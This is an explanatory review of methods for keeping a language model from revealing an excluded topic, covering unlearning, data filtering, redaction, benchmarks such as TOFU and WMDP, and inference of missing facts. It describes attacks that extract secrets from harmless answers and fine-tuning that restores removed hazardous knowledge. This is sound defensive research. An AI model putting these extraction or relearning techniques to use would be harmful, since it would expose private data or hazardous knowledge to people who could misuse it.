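# Negative data exclusion for language models: making a model avoid a topic so that it does not leak

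## What it means to exclude a topic from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it from the web, and the model can reproduce a good deal of their content. It should not reveal some of that content, such as a private person's details, a chapter of a copyrighted novel, a company's internal figures, or technical knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. The excluded topic is the information a developer wants the model never to reveal. A leak is any output that discloses this information, whether word for word, in paraphrase or by clear implication.

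### How a model comes to hold information

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and uses its weights, billions of adjustable numbers arranged in layers, to compute a probability for every token that could follow. At each layer, the model computes hidden states, which are long vectors of numbers that encode the text so far.

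Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model works through the whole collection. At each step a formula called the loss measures how badly the model predicted the actual next token. The gradient of the loss shows, for every weight, which direction of change would make the loss grow, and the training program moves each weight slightly the other way. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples, often questions with answers. For a question q with an answer a, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, write the fine-tuning loss as

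ℓ = −(1/|a|) · Σᵢ log P(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁; w)

Here w is the model's weights, |a| is the number of tokens in the answer, and P is the probability the model gives to the answer's i-th token, given the question and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss is zero when the model gives every correct token a probability of 1. Lowering the loss makes the desired answer more likely, but it does not store the fact in a separate location from which someone could later remove it.

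*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) warns against thinking of a model as a database, where information can be removed by deleting a row. Many documents together shape the patterns in a model. The model memorises some passages almost exactly, but most of what it learns is generalisation, and nobody can cleanly locate one document's contribution.

### Why a developer may want to keep information in

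Privacy was the original motive. Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Many researchers think this right covers trained models as well as stored records, although Bogen and colleagues note that this is still disputed. Copyright came next. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. The concern with hazardous knowledge is different because no individual has a claim to the information and the harm lies in what a user might do with it.

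Confidential material often reaches a model only in the text supplied with a user's question, without entering the weights. A company may include an instruction to keep the material private, but the model can still leak it in ways that are hard to see. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight commercial models had to protect a secret number while answering harmless, unrelated prompts. Adversaries could recover secrets by analysing those answers, and they extracted full Social Security numbers from an agent built to resemble a commercial product.

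### One fact and two questions

The running example comes from *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses it to introduce CURE, a system that checks and rewrites a model's draft answers. Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a fictional Taiwanese author of books on leadership. The fact to exclude is that her father is a civil engineer.

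A user can ask about the excluded topic directly, by asking what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does, or indirectly, by asking about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books without naming her. Both questions are clean queries, meaning the user isn't trying to get around the protection.

An unprotected model answers both the direct and the indirect question correctly. Kim and colleagues show that two kinds of protection changed only the answer to the direct question. With the method that altered the model's weights, the answer was a jumble of words and numbers. With the method that screened incoming questions, it was a garbled name and the wrong profession. The indirect question still produced "civil engineer" under both methods. Both blocked the fact when the question named the author, but anyone who described her instead could still get it, including a reader who had forgotten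 her name.

### The aim, stated formally

Kim and colleagues put the goal in one line:

Pr[ y ∈ Y(k) | x; M′ ] ≤ ε for every query x and every k in K, with C(M′) ≈ C(M)

M is the original model and M′ the protected one. K is the set of excluded facts, and k is one such fact, such as the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. The letter x stands for a query and y for the model's response. Y(k) is the set of responses that would reveal k, and ε (epsilon) is a small tolerance. C is a model's overall capability on everything outside K. For any query, the chance that M′ reveals an excluded fact must stay below ε, and M′ must otherwise be about as capable as M. The condition on C rules out a model that avoids leaks by producing nothing useful.

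Nobody can list every response in Y(k), because a response can reveal k without stating it directly. Y(k) contains the sentence "he is a civil engineer", but also a remark that he spent his working life designing bridges. Kim and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-4o, judge the answers, and counted as a leak only information that the question did not already reveal.

The words "every query" are the hardest part to verify, because testers can try only a sample of queries. The tolerance also applies to a single answer, so the chance of a leak grows as people ask more questions. If each answer leaks independently with probability ε, the chance of at least one leak in n answers is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, that chance is about 63% over 1,000 answers.

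Ren and colleagues instead want the protected model's outputs to come as close as possible to those of a hypothetical model retrained from scratch without the forget set, the examples whose content should disappear. Under this ideal, performance on the retain set, the examples that should be unaffected, stays the same by construction. A model that meets this ideal usually also meets the aim of Kim and colleagues, but not always. A retrained model might sometimes guess "civil engineer" because it is a common profession, and that normal guess would reveal the excluded fact to the user. Conversely, a model that refuses every question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa reveals no profession, but it behaves very differently from a model that has never encountered her name, and the refusal suggests that there is something to hide.

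### Four states that look alike from outside

Suppose the model no longer answers "civil engineer" when asked directly. This could have any of four causes, each at a different stage between collecting the training text and delivering an answer.

| State | Where the fact is | Methods that aim for this state | When they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Not in the model | Data filtering: removing or masking text about the topic | Before or during training |
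| Removed from the weights | Formerly in the weights, now gone | Unlearning; training that confines the topic to parts a developer can delete | After training, or during it in preparation for deletion |
| Held but suppressed | Still in the weights or in the supplied text | Instructions; steering of hidden states; many forms of unlearning | After training or while the model answers |
| Generated but caught | In the draft answer | Output filters, which block or change an answer before the user sees it | After the model has drafted an answer |

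Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned the forget set. It appears in two rows because a model can behave as if it lacks knowledge that it still contains. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by whether their designers intend to remove knowledge or suppress it, and report growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it. The second row therefore describes a goal, and a method's name does not prove that the method achieves it.

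The differences matter when someone has a copy of the weights, because they can run the model without its output filter or its instructions. They can also try relearning, which is further training to bring excluded knowledge back, and this is easier if the fact is still in the weights. A legal duty to erase may depend on what remains in the weights. Ren and colleagues observe that data protection law may call for removal, while suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge.

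A model can reveal a fact that was never in its training data. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records. When a user supplies that person's age group and address, the model infers a health condition from what it learned about similar people. An output filter needs some representation of the excluded topic to recognise it, so the information may remain in the system around the model even after it is removed from the model itself.

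Who can use a method also depends on when it acts. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers and divided the methods into those that act during training, after it, and while the model answers. Only the original builder can filter the pretraining data, and retraining a large model for each new deletion request costs too much to be practical. Anyone who holds the weights can try unlearning. A company that rents access to someone else's model can usually use only instructions and filters.

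### Accidental and elicited leaks

Leaks can be accidental, occurring in ordinary use when nobody is trying to obtain the information, or elicited by someone who is. Formally, the accidental risk is the probability of a leak averaged over the questions people normally ask, while the elicited risk is the highest probability that a determined person can achieve. An instruction never to discuss Hsiao Yun-Hwa's family could bring the average close to zero and still leave one phrasing that gets the information every time. That may be acceptable in a bookshop's assistant, but it would be a poor safeguard for hazardous knowledge in a model whose weights anyone can download.

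In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much chat models of the time copied in ordinary use. They gave the models everyday tasks, such as writing a travel post or a tutorial, and searched the web for matching text. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the output fell within strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online, though many of these were stock phrases. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000, so serious copying was rare, but it happened without anyone trying to cause it.

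In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared ordinary and adversarial prompting on three models whose training text is public and searchable. In the adversarial condition, each model continued a training document from its first 50 tokens. Between 9.0% and 13.6% of the continuations contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. The figure was 0.4% to 0.9% for everyday sentences and 1.4% to 2.8% for sentences chosen for their closeness to the training material. When the models answered each everyday sentence ten times, 3.3% to 7.2% of the sentences led to at least one such passage.

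With no prompt, the copying rate ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%, and in three of four pairings of model and training collection, near-verbatim copying was about as common as under attack, or more common. Most of the long passages were licences, computer code and other boilerplate. Even so, a developer cannot conclude from a low rate under one kind of attack that ordinary use must be safer. Barmina and colleagues studied models without the later training that turns them into chat assistants. Their search also finds only copied text, so it would miss a fact stated in new words, such as the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father.

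A harmless prompt does not prove that a leak is accidental. The adversaries in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* worked from answers to innocent requests, so a filter on incoming questions would find nothing suspicious.

### TOFU and WMDP

Researchers commonly measure exclusion with two benchmarks, or standard tests. One is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which stands in for the privacy case. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, including Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors do not exist, no pretraining text mentions them, so the experimenter controls exactly where the model's knowledge of them comes from. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

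The experimenter first fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, which is to say 2, 10 or 20 authors. A second model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, shows what genuine ignorance looks like. Scoring has two parts:

- **Forget quality** compares the two models on the forgotten authors. For each question, the truth ratio divides the average probability of several false answers by the probability of a paraphrased true one, after an adjustment for length. A statistical test then asks whether the two models' ratios follow the same distribution. A high p-value means that the test cannot tell them apart.
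- **Model utility** combines nine scores: three measures on each of three sets of questions, about the remaining fictional authors, real authors and general world facts. It is a harmonic mean, so one very low score drags down the total.

TOFU simplifies the real problem in ways that Maini and colleagues acknowledge. It supplies the exact forget set, whereas a developer with a real deletion request must first find the relevant text. The prompt used to generate its questions also required each one to include the author's full name, so the original test consists of direct questions. Kim and colleagues had to create the indirect ones.

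The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a benchmark for hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, could not publish a test made of dangerous information, so experts wrote multiple-choice questions on material that leads up to it, is closely related to it or is a component of it. The published version has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. The four models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions, which gives a sense of the usual range.

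A successful method should lower the score towards 25% and preserve general knowledge, which researchers usually check with MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. The forget set contains documents on the hazardous subjects rather than the test questions, because the method has to generalise from samples to a whole field. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup, with ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set.

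Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine that knowledge into a working plan. However, a model that suppresses its knowledge can also score low. Some questions can also overstate a model's knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models all correctly answered 405 of the biology questions, nearly a third, from the answer options alone, which left 868 as a sounder test. Multiple-choice questions are also far from conversation, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the chemistry questions do not show whether a model would give hazardous help to a user who asked for it.

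## Filtering the topic out of the training data

Developers filter the training data to try to keep the excluded topic out of the model. If no training text mentions what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does, the model can't memorise it. Finding the text to remove is hard because a pretraining collection can hold hundreds of millions of documents. Software has to choose which ones to drop, and each wrong choice either leaves some of the topic in or discards harmless text.

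*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering of training data for safety. Filtering is also common for models of biological sequences. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Companies that build language models have published little about what they removed or how well their filters worked, so most of the evidence comes from research models.

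### A keyword search followed by a classifier

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute built the filter in *Deep Ignorance* to remove the kind of biology that WMDP tests. It works in four steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads 15,231 papers on hazardous subjects and lists their specialist terms. It then checks each term again for relevance. The researchers keep a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences are in such papers, which leaves a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
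2. A program searches every training document for these terms. Documents that contain fewer than two go straight into the training set. This search clears 91.58% of the pretraining documents.
3. The remaining documents go to a classifier, a small model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled examples. It reads each document in chunks and estimates the probability that a chunk contains hazardous material.
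4. The program drops the document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105, or about 1%, because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping hazardous text.

The search takes almost no computation, and the classifier only has to process the text that the search flags. Building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About half of that went into generating extra examples for the classifier, and this amount does not grow with the size of the model.

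The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. For one model, they used a "strong" filter that dropped everything the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the final stage. For another, they used a "weak" filter that worked the same way in the first stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

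| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

The multiple-choice scores are for the 868 sounder questions described earlier. In the version with hidden options, the model sees only the question, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. Guessing would score 25% on both versions. The filtered models therefore scored at chance when they could not compare the options, and about 9 or 10 points above chance when they could. Some of those extra points may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, but we cannot rule out leftover knowledge from these scores.

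General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, so it is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. The unfiltered model scored only 52.79% on the full WMDP biology test, far below the 2026 models mentioned earlier, so it had less hazardous knowledge to lose.

### What happens when someone supplies the missing knowledge

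Anyone who has a filtered model's weights can try to teach it the missing topic. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning their models on WMDP's collection of papers about hazardous biology. The longest runs covered 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after training. The comparison methods included circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles the hidden states for hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

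*Deep Ignorance* nevertheless calls this "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Someone with the skill and equipment to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good training text to be scarcer, because WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. That protection may weaken as models need fewer examples to learn.

Supplying the information in the prompt is much easier. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. Filtering keeps a model from memorising information but not from using it when it appears in the prompt. For example, a model that has never encountered the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father could still repeat it from a search result.

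How much this matters depends on why the developer excluded the topic. If a search tool can find hazardous information, the user could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. Filtering the training data does not protect confidential material in a user's documents. A company that keeps its weights private could also use this gap to give trusted users a version connected to a specialist database, while everyone else gets the same model without it.

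Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail most of the questions even when it was given the abstract. However, no combination of defences worked when the model was first fine-tuned and then given the abstract with the questions.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a filter sorts documents:

precision = on-topic documents flagged / all documents flagged

recall = on-topic documents flagged / all on-topic documents

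Raising a filter's threshold usually improves its precision, so it discards less harmless text, but reduces its recall, so more text on the topic stays in. When *Deep Ignorance* raised its threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 and used the classifier throughout training, it removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier has 44% precision and 98% recall. In *Deep Ignorance* itself, these figures are for the keyword blocklist, which is the entire strong filter. For every 1,000 documents the filter flags, 440 are on the topic and 560 are harmless, and it misses about 9 other on-topic documents.

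Both figures come from a test set that looks very different from the web. More than a third of its documents are on the topic, and most of those are scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. The blocklist had already flagged every web document in the set, so the test cannot measure how much relevant web text the blocklist misses. The blocklist's real recall could be well below 98%.

The flagged web documents allow a more realistic estimate of precision. Llama 3.3 70B classified about 75,000 of them and labeled only 8,538 (11.4%) as on topic. The strong filter dropped roughly 34.5 million documents in the first stage of training, so if that sample is typical, some 30 million of them may have been harmless.

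Even with the classifier's help, the filter removed a news report about oil prices during a wave of COVID-19, an encyclopaedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. The pandemic had spread medical vocabulary into writing on almost every subject. General ability probably held up because the 30 million removed documents were less than a tenth of the collection. A benchmark average could also hide lost knowledge of a small related subject.

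### Filtering single tokens

Text about the excluded topic often appears in documents about something else. A long profile of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, for example, may mention her father's profession once. Filtering whole documents would either discard the entire profile or leave that fact in. Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens and compare two ways of doing it.

Loss masking keeps a flagged token in the text but takes it out of the loss. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of a document and w is the model's weights, the training loss becomes

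ℓ = −Σᵢ mᵢ · log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁; w)

where mᵢ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for every other. Training then never makes the words "civil engineer" more likely after the father's name. The model still reads those words when it predicts what follows, though. If the sentence goes on to mention the bridges he designed, and the filter fails to flag that part, the model can learn a connection between the two.

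Removal masks the loss on flagged tokens and also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the original never appears in the model's input. The gaps this leaves make the remaining text harder to learn from.

Rathi and Radford could not afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the excluded topic and tried to preserve biology and other subjects. To label medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into features that people can often interpret. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that the filter would catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just its last word. Running this procedure on the full training collection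 would have cost too much, so they used its labels to train a much smaller classifier.

They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The token classifier scored 0.894 on web text, and a comparable document classifier scored 0.941. Although documents were easier to classify, filtering tokens produced better models. In 521-million-parameter models trained with 3% to 50% of the tokens removed, token filtering harmed biology knowledge less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

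The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and when the researchers flipped additional labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removal, which removes nearly all of the topic along with a lot of harmless text. A larger model can then learn the harmless subjects from what is left, although Rathi and Radford found that this aggressive filtering lowered performance in all areas. Selective gradient masking, proposed by Shilov and colleagues, is meant to tolerate labelling errors by training the topic into parts of the model that a developer can delete.

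### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

The researchers trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured each one's loss on medical text. For the largest model, they report a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The calculation is

slowdown = C / C₀(L)

C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and L is its loss on medical text. C₀(L) is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. The slowdown does not measure how hard it is to restore the knowledge, which is far easier.

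The 7,000-fold figure also depends on a fitted line. In these experiments, training text grows in proportion to model size, so computation grows roughly with the square of model size. The 1.8-billion-parameter model needed about 900 times the computation of the 61-million-parameter one. A factor of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series, so the figure appears to come from extending the line past the data. The 30-fold figure for documents is within the range of the data and is more reliable. Either way, both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

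The largest filtered models also showed little medical knowledge on other tests. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked ordinary health questions, the token-filtered models gave correct answers at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. They still responded, and some of their answers were fluent but false, including one that began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". A developer who filters out a topic still has to decide how the model should respond to questions about it.

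### How quickly filtered models relearn

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text it takes to bring a protected model back to the unfiltered model's loss. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards a random vector. In a similar experiment, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also ran a similar experiment, again using medicine, and added a step to filtering.

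| Study | Model | Fine-tuning text needed to match the unfiltered model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters, medicine excluded | Compared with RMU: 1.5 times as much for document filtering, 3 times for loss masking, 13 times for token removal |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, biology excluded | 13 million tokens for RMU, 85 million for filtering out biology, 92 million for also filtering out related sciences |
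| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters, medicine excluded | 0.10 million tokens for document filtering, 0.23 million for token removal, 2.09 million for document filtering with the added step |

Filtering out single tokens worked better than filtering out whole documents in both studies that compared them, and filtering worked better than RMU in both studies that tested the two separately. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as durable as RMU in Rathi and Radford's study, but about 6.5 times as durable in the study by Shilov and colleagues.

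The absolute numbers differ even more, from 100,000 tokens to 85 million for much the same kind of filter. A likely reason is that the filtered models had different targets to match. Shilov and colleagues compared theirs with a model trained on all of Wikipedia's biology articles. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model got its medical training from educational web pages, while the fine-tuning and the test both used medical research papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. Matching a loss is also different from regaining the ability to answer hard questions, which is closer to what *Deep Ignorance* measured.

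After every 50 ordinary training steps, DETER adds one step in the opposite direction on some of the documents that the filter removed, which makes their text less likely. At 1.03 billion parameters, relearning the topic took about 20 times as much fine-tuning as it did after filtering alone, compared with 3 times at 113 million. General loss was only slightly higher than without any filtering. But 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning is still only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning well past that point, the model's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

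### Rewriting or redacting a document

Developers can also keep unsafe text but change how it is presented, as Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did in *Safety Pretraining* with much of the unsafe material they found. They scored each document for risk with two classifiers and used the higher score to miss as little as possible. A language model then rewrote risky documents as lessons, podcasts or conversations, producing over 100 billion tokens of new training text.

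One original web page showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and no real explanation. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. The model still learns that the event happened, but in a context that condemns it.

The complete method also included ordinary filtering, examples of refusals and special tags on harmful passages. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but this result does not show how much the rewriting contributed. Rewriting is also a poor fit for excluding a fact, because it deliberately preserves the information. A rewritten page about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's family would be more considerate but would still give her father's profession.

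The *Deep Ignorance* researchers rewrote hazardous papers to make them false, hoping that a model trained on them would be harder to correct later, but this didn't work. Relearning became slightly slower on multiple-choice tests, but on other tests the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology vocabulary helped the models guess, even when the claims were wrong.

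Redaction keeps the document and deletes only the sensitive details, much as token removal does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes its use for a current model with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text. The developer, Reflection, used automated tools to detect personal and sexual content and remove or redact it, and scrubbed sensitive personal details from all of the pretraining data. It also removed duplicate passages, because a model is more likely to memorise text that it sees repeatedly. The report gives precision and recall for the tools that detect blank or garbled pages in scanned documents, but its section on this filtering gives no error rates, so readers can't judge how well Reflection removed private information.

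Measuring redaction is harder than measuring page quality, because whether a detail is sensitive depends on its context. For example, "civil engineer" is harmless in a job advertisement but private in a note about a named person's family. *RedactionBench* (2026) argues that existing tests do not resemble real documents, so it is unclear whether tools that pass them will work in practice. It also notes that none of the 30 most downloaded redaction models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face came from peer-reviewed work.

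Even a correct redaction can leave information that identifies the person. If the tool deletes Hsiao Yun-Hwa's name but leaves a description of her, the model can learn to connect the description with her father's profession and will still answer the indirect question.

### Whether a model must know a topic to decline it

Filtering may make a model worse at refusing, because a model that has never learned what a dangerous request looks like might fail to recognise one and try to help. Research on toxic language gives some support to this concern. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on different proportions of toxic and clean text. The models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly in their hidden states. Methods that adjust the hidden states while a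 model answers could then remove the toxicity with less loss of general ability.

*Deep Ignorance* reports a similar result from testing two models from Maini, Goyal and colleagues, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than the other, and it was considerably easier to mislead with prompts containing examples of that behaviour.

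Rathi and Radford tested the objection directly with medical knowledge. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse consumer health questions and answer other requests normally, then tried new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

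The result contradicts the objection for one kind of filtering and partly supports it for another. The distinction matters because most of the filters described here, including the one in *Deep Ignorance*, remove whole documents.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a model with no medical training can apply a simple rule of refusing when the words are unfamiliar. That rule doesn't work for toxic text, which consists mostly of ordinary words that the model has often seen in harmless sentences, so the model has to learn what makes a combination offensive. *Deep Ignorance* makes a related distinction between knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, and tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which it can pick up almost anywhere. Filtering should therefore work better on knowledge. The evidence so far fits this, but it comes from a handful of experiments on fairly small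 models.

Refusing whatever is unfamiliar is also a crude policy. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models struggled to tell text on neurology from text on infectious disease, although they could still tell medical text from other text. A developer could therefore not easily teach such a model to discuss one branch of the excluded topic and decline another. Teaching a model to decline questions about a single private person, such as Hsiao Yun-Hwa, is probably harder still, because her name is one of millions that are unfamiliar to a model that has never read about her.

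Developers can teach refusal during pretraining as well as after it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes turning the most harmful training examples into requests followed by polite refusals, and mixing these into the ordinary text. The model then reads the kinds of request it should decline without reading the answers. For an excluded fact, these examples need to be written carefully, because a refusal that names Hsiao Yun-Hwa and her father's profession would put back into the training data what the filter took out.

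## How a model can regain a topic left out of its training data

A filter removes documents about the excluded topic, but the remaining documents may still contain clues to it. A model can sometimes combine these clues to infer the missing facts. General training also makes it easier for a model to learn skills it was not trained on, so it can later learn them from a small amount of text.

### Inferring a fact from scattered clues

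Suppose a developer deletes every statement that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer. One remaining document might mention that he inspected a dam, and another that he sat an exam in structural design. Neither gives his profession, but someone who read both could guess it. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes the general ability of a model to reach a conclusion that takes real reasoning, even though the reasoning does not appear in its context.

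Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could work out missing information from clues in their training data. They chose five large cities, including Paris, and gave each a meaningless name such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements giving the distance or direction between one of the renamed cities and a known city. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement revealed the location. They also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

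Ten models trained this way were asked which cities the names stood for. On average, they named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked about the local food, with wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the correct option a probability of 57%. The training statements never mentioned food or identified a city.

The models seem to have made the inference during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. Evans suggests that training compresses the data. The model already encodes where Paris is, so treating "City 50337" as another name for Paris is a compact way to predict thousands of distances.

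The city experiment was one of five tasks:

| Task | Training examples | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions between places | Which real city a name stood for | GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but the answers separated models trained on a 70% coin from those trained on an 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and 8 of 8 for GPT-4 |
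| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | The definition of each function | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed functions, chosen at random | Which two functions produced them | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | Each hidden value | GPT-3.5 gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

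Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both. They still called the ability unreliable, because results varied widely and depended on the question's wording. They thought models of that time were unlikely to manage the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

The training sets also made the task easier than it would be in practice. They contained only clues, and in four of the five tasks each clue came with a consistent name. In an ordinary training collection, the clues about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father would be spread among billions of unrelated sentences, and some might not name him. However, the researchers note that the greater variety of ordinary text could help a model make such inferences.

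### Later tests on stronger models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now far behind the best models, so these success rates are a historical baseline. Later tests have mostly measured related abilities. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices that never described the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as inclined to take risks. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the city experiment because in both, the model infers a pattern shared by many training examples.

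In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2025) tested how well models combine facts they already know when they have to answer without writing out any steps. One question asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of such two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. On three-step questions the scores were 3.9% and 34%, and on four-step questions every model was at or near chance.

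Gemini scored 60% with meaningless filler (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question, and 46% without it. There is a small chance that these scores are too high, because Gemini's hidden reasoning could not be switched off directly.

This is only indirect evidence about the city experiment, because Greenblatt's questions require a model to combine known facts while it answers, whereas the city experiment required it to discover a fact during training. But combining known facts can also cause a leak. A model that knows which firm Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father worked for, and what that firm's staff do, could work out his profession when somebody asks. This should be easier if the model can write out its reasoning.

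Greenblatt also points to earlier work in which models were much worse at combining facts from fine-tuning than facts from pretraining. Models learn about TOFU's fictional authors through fine-tuning, so tests based on TOFU may understate how easily a model could deduce an excluded fact about a real person.

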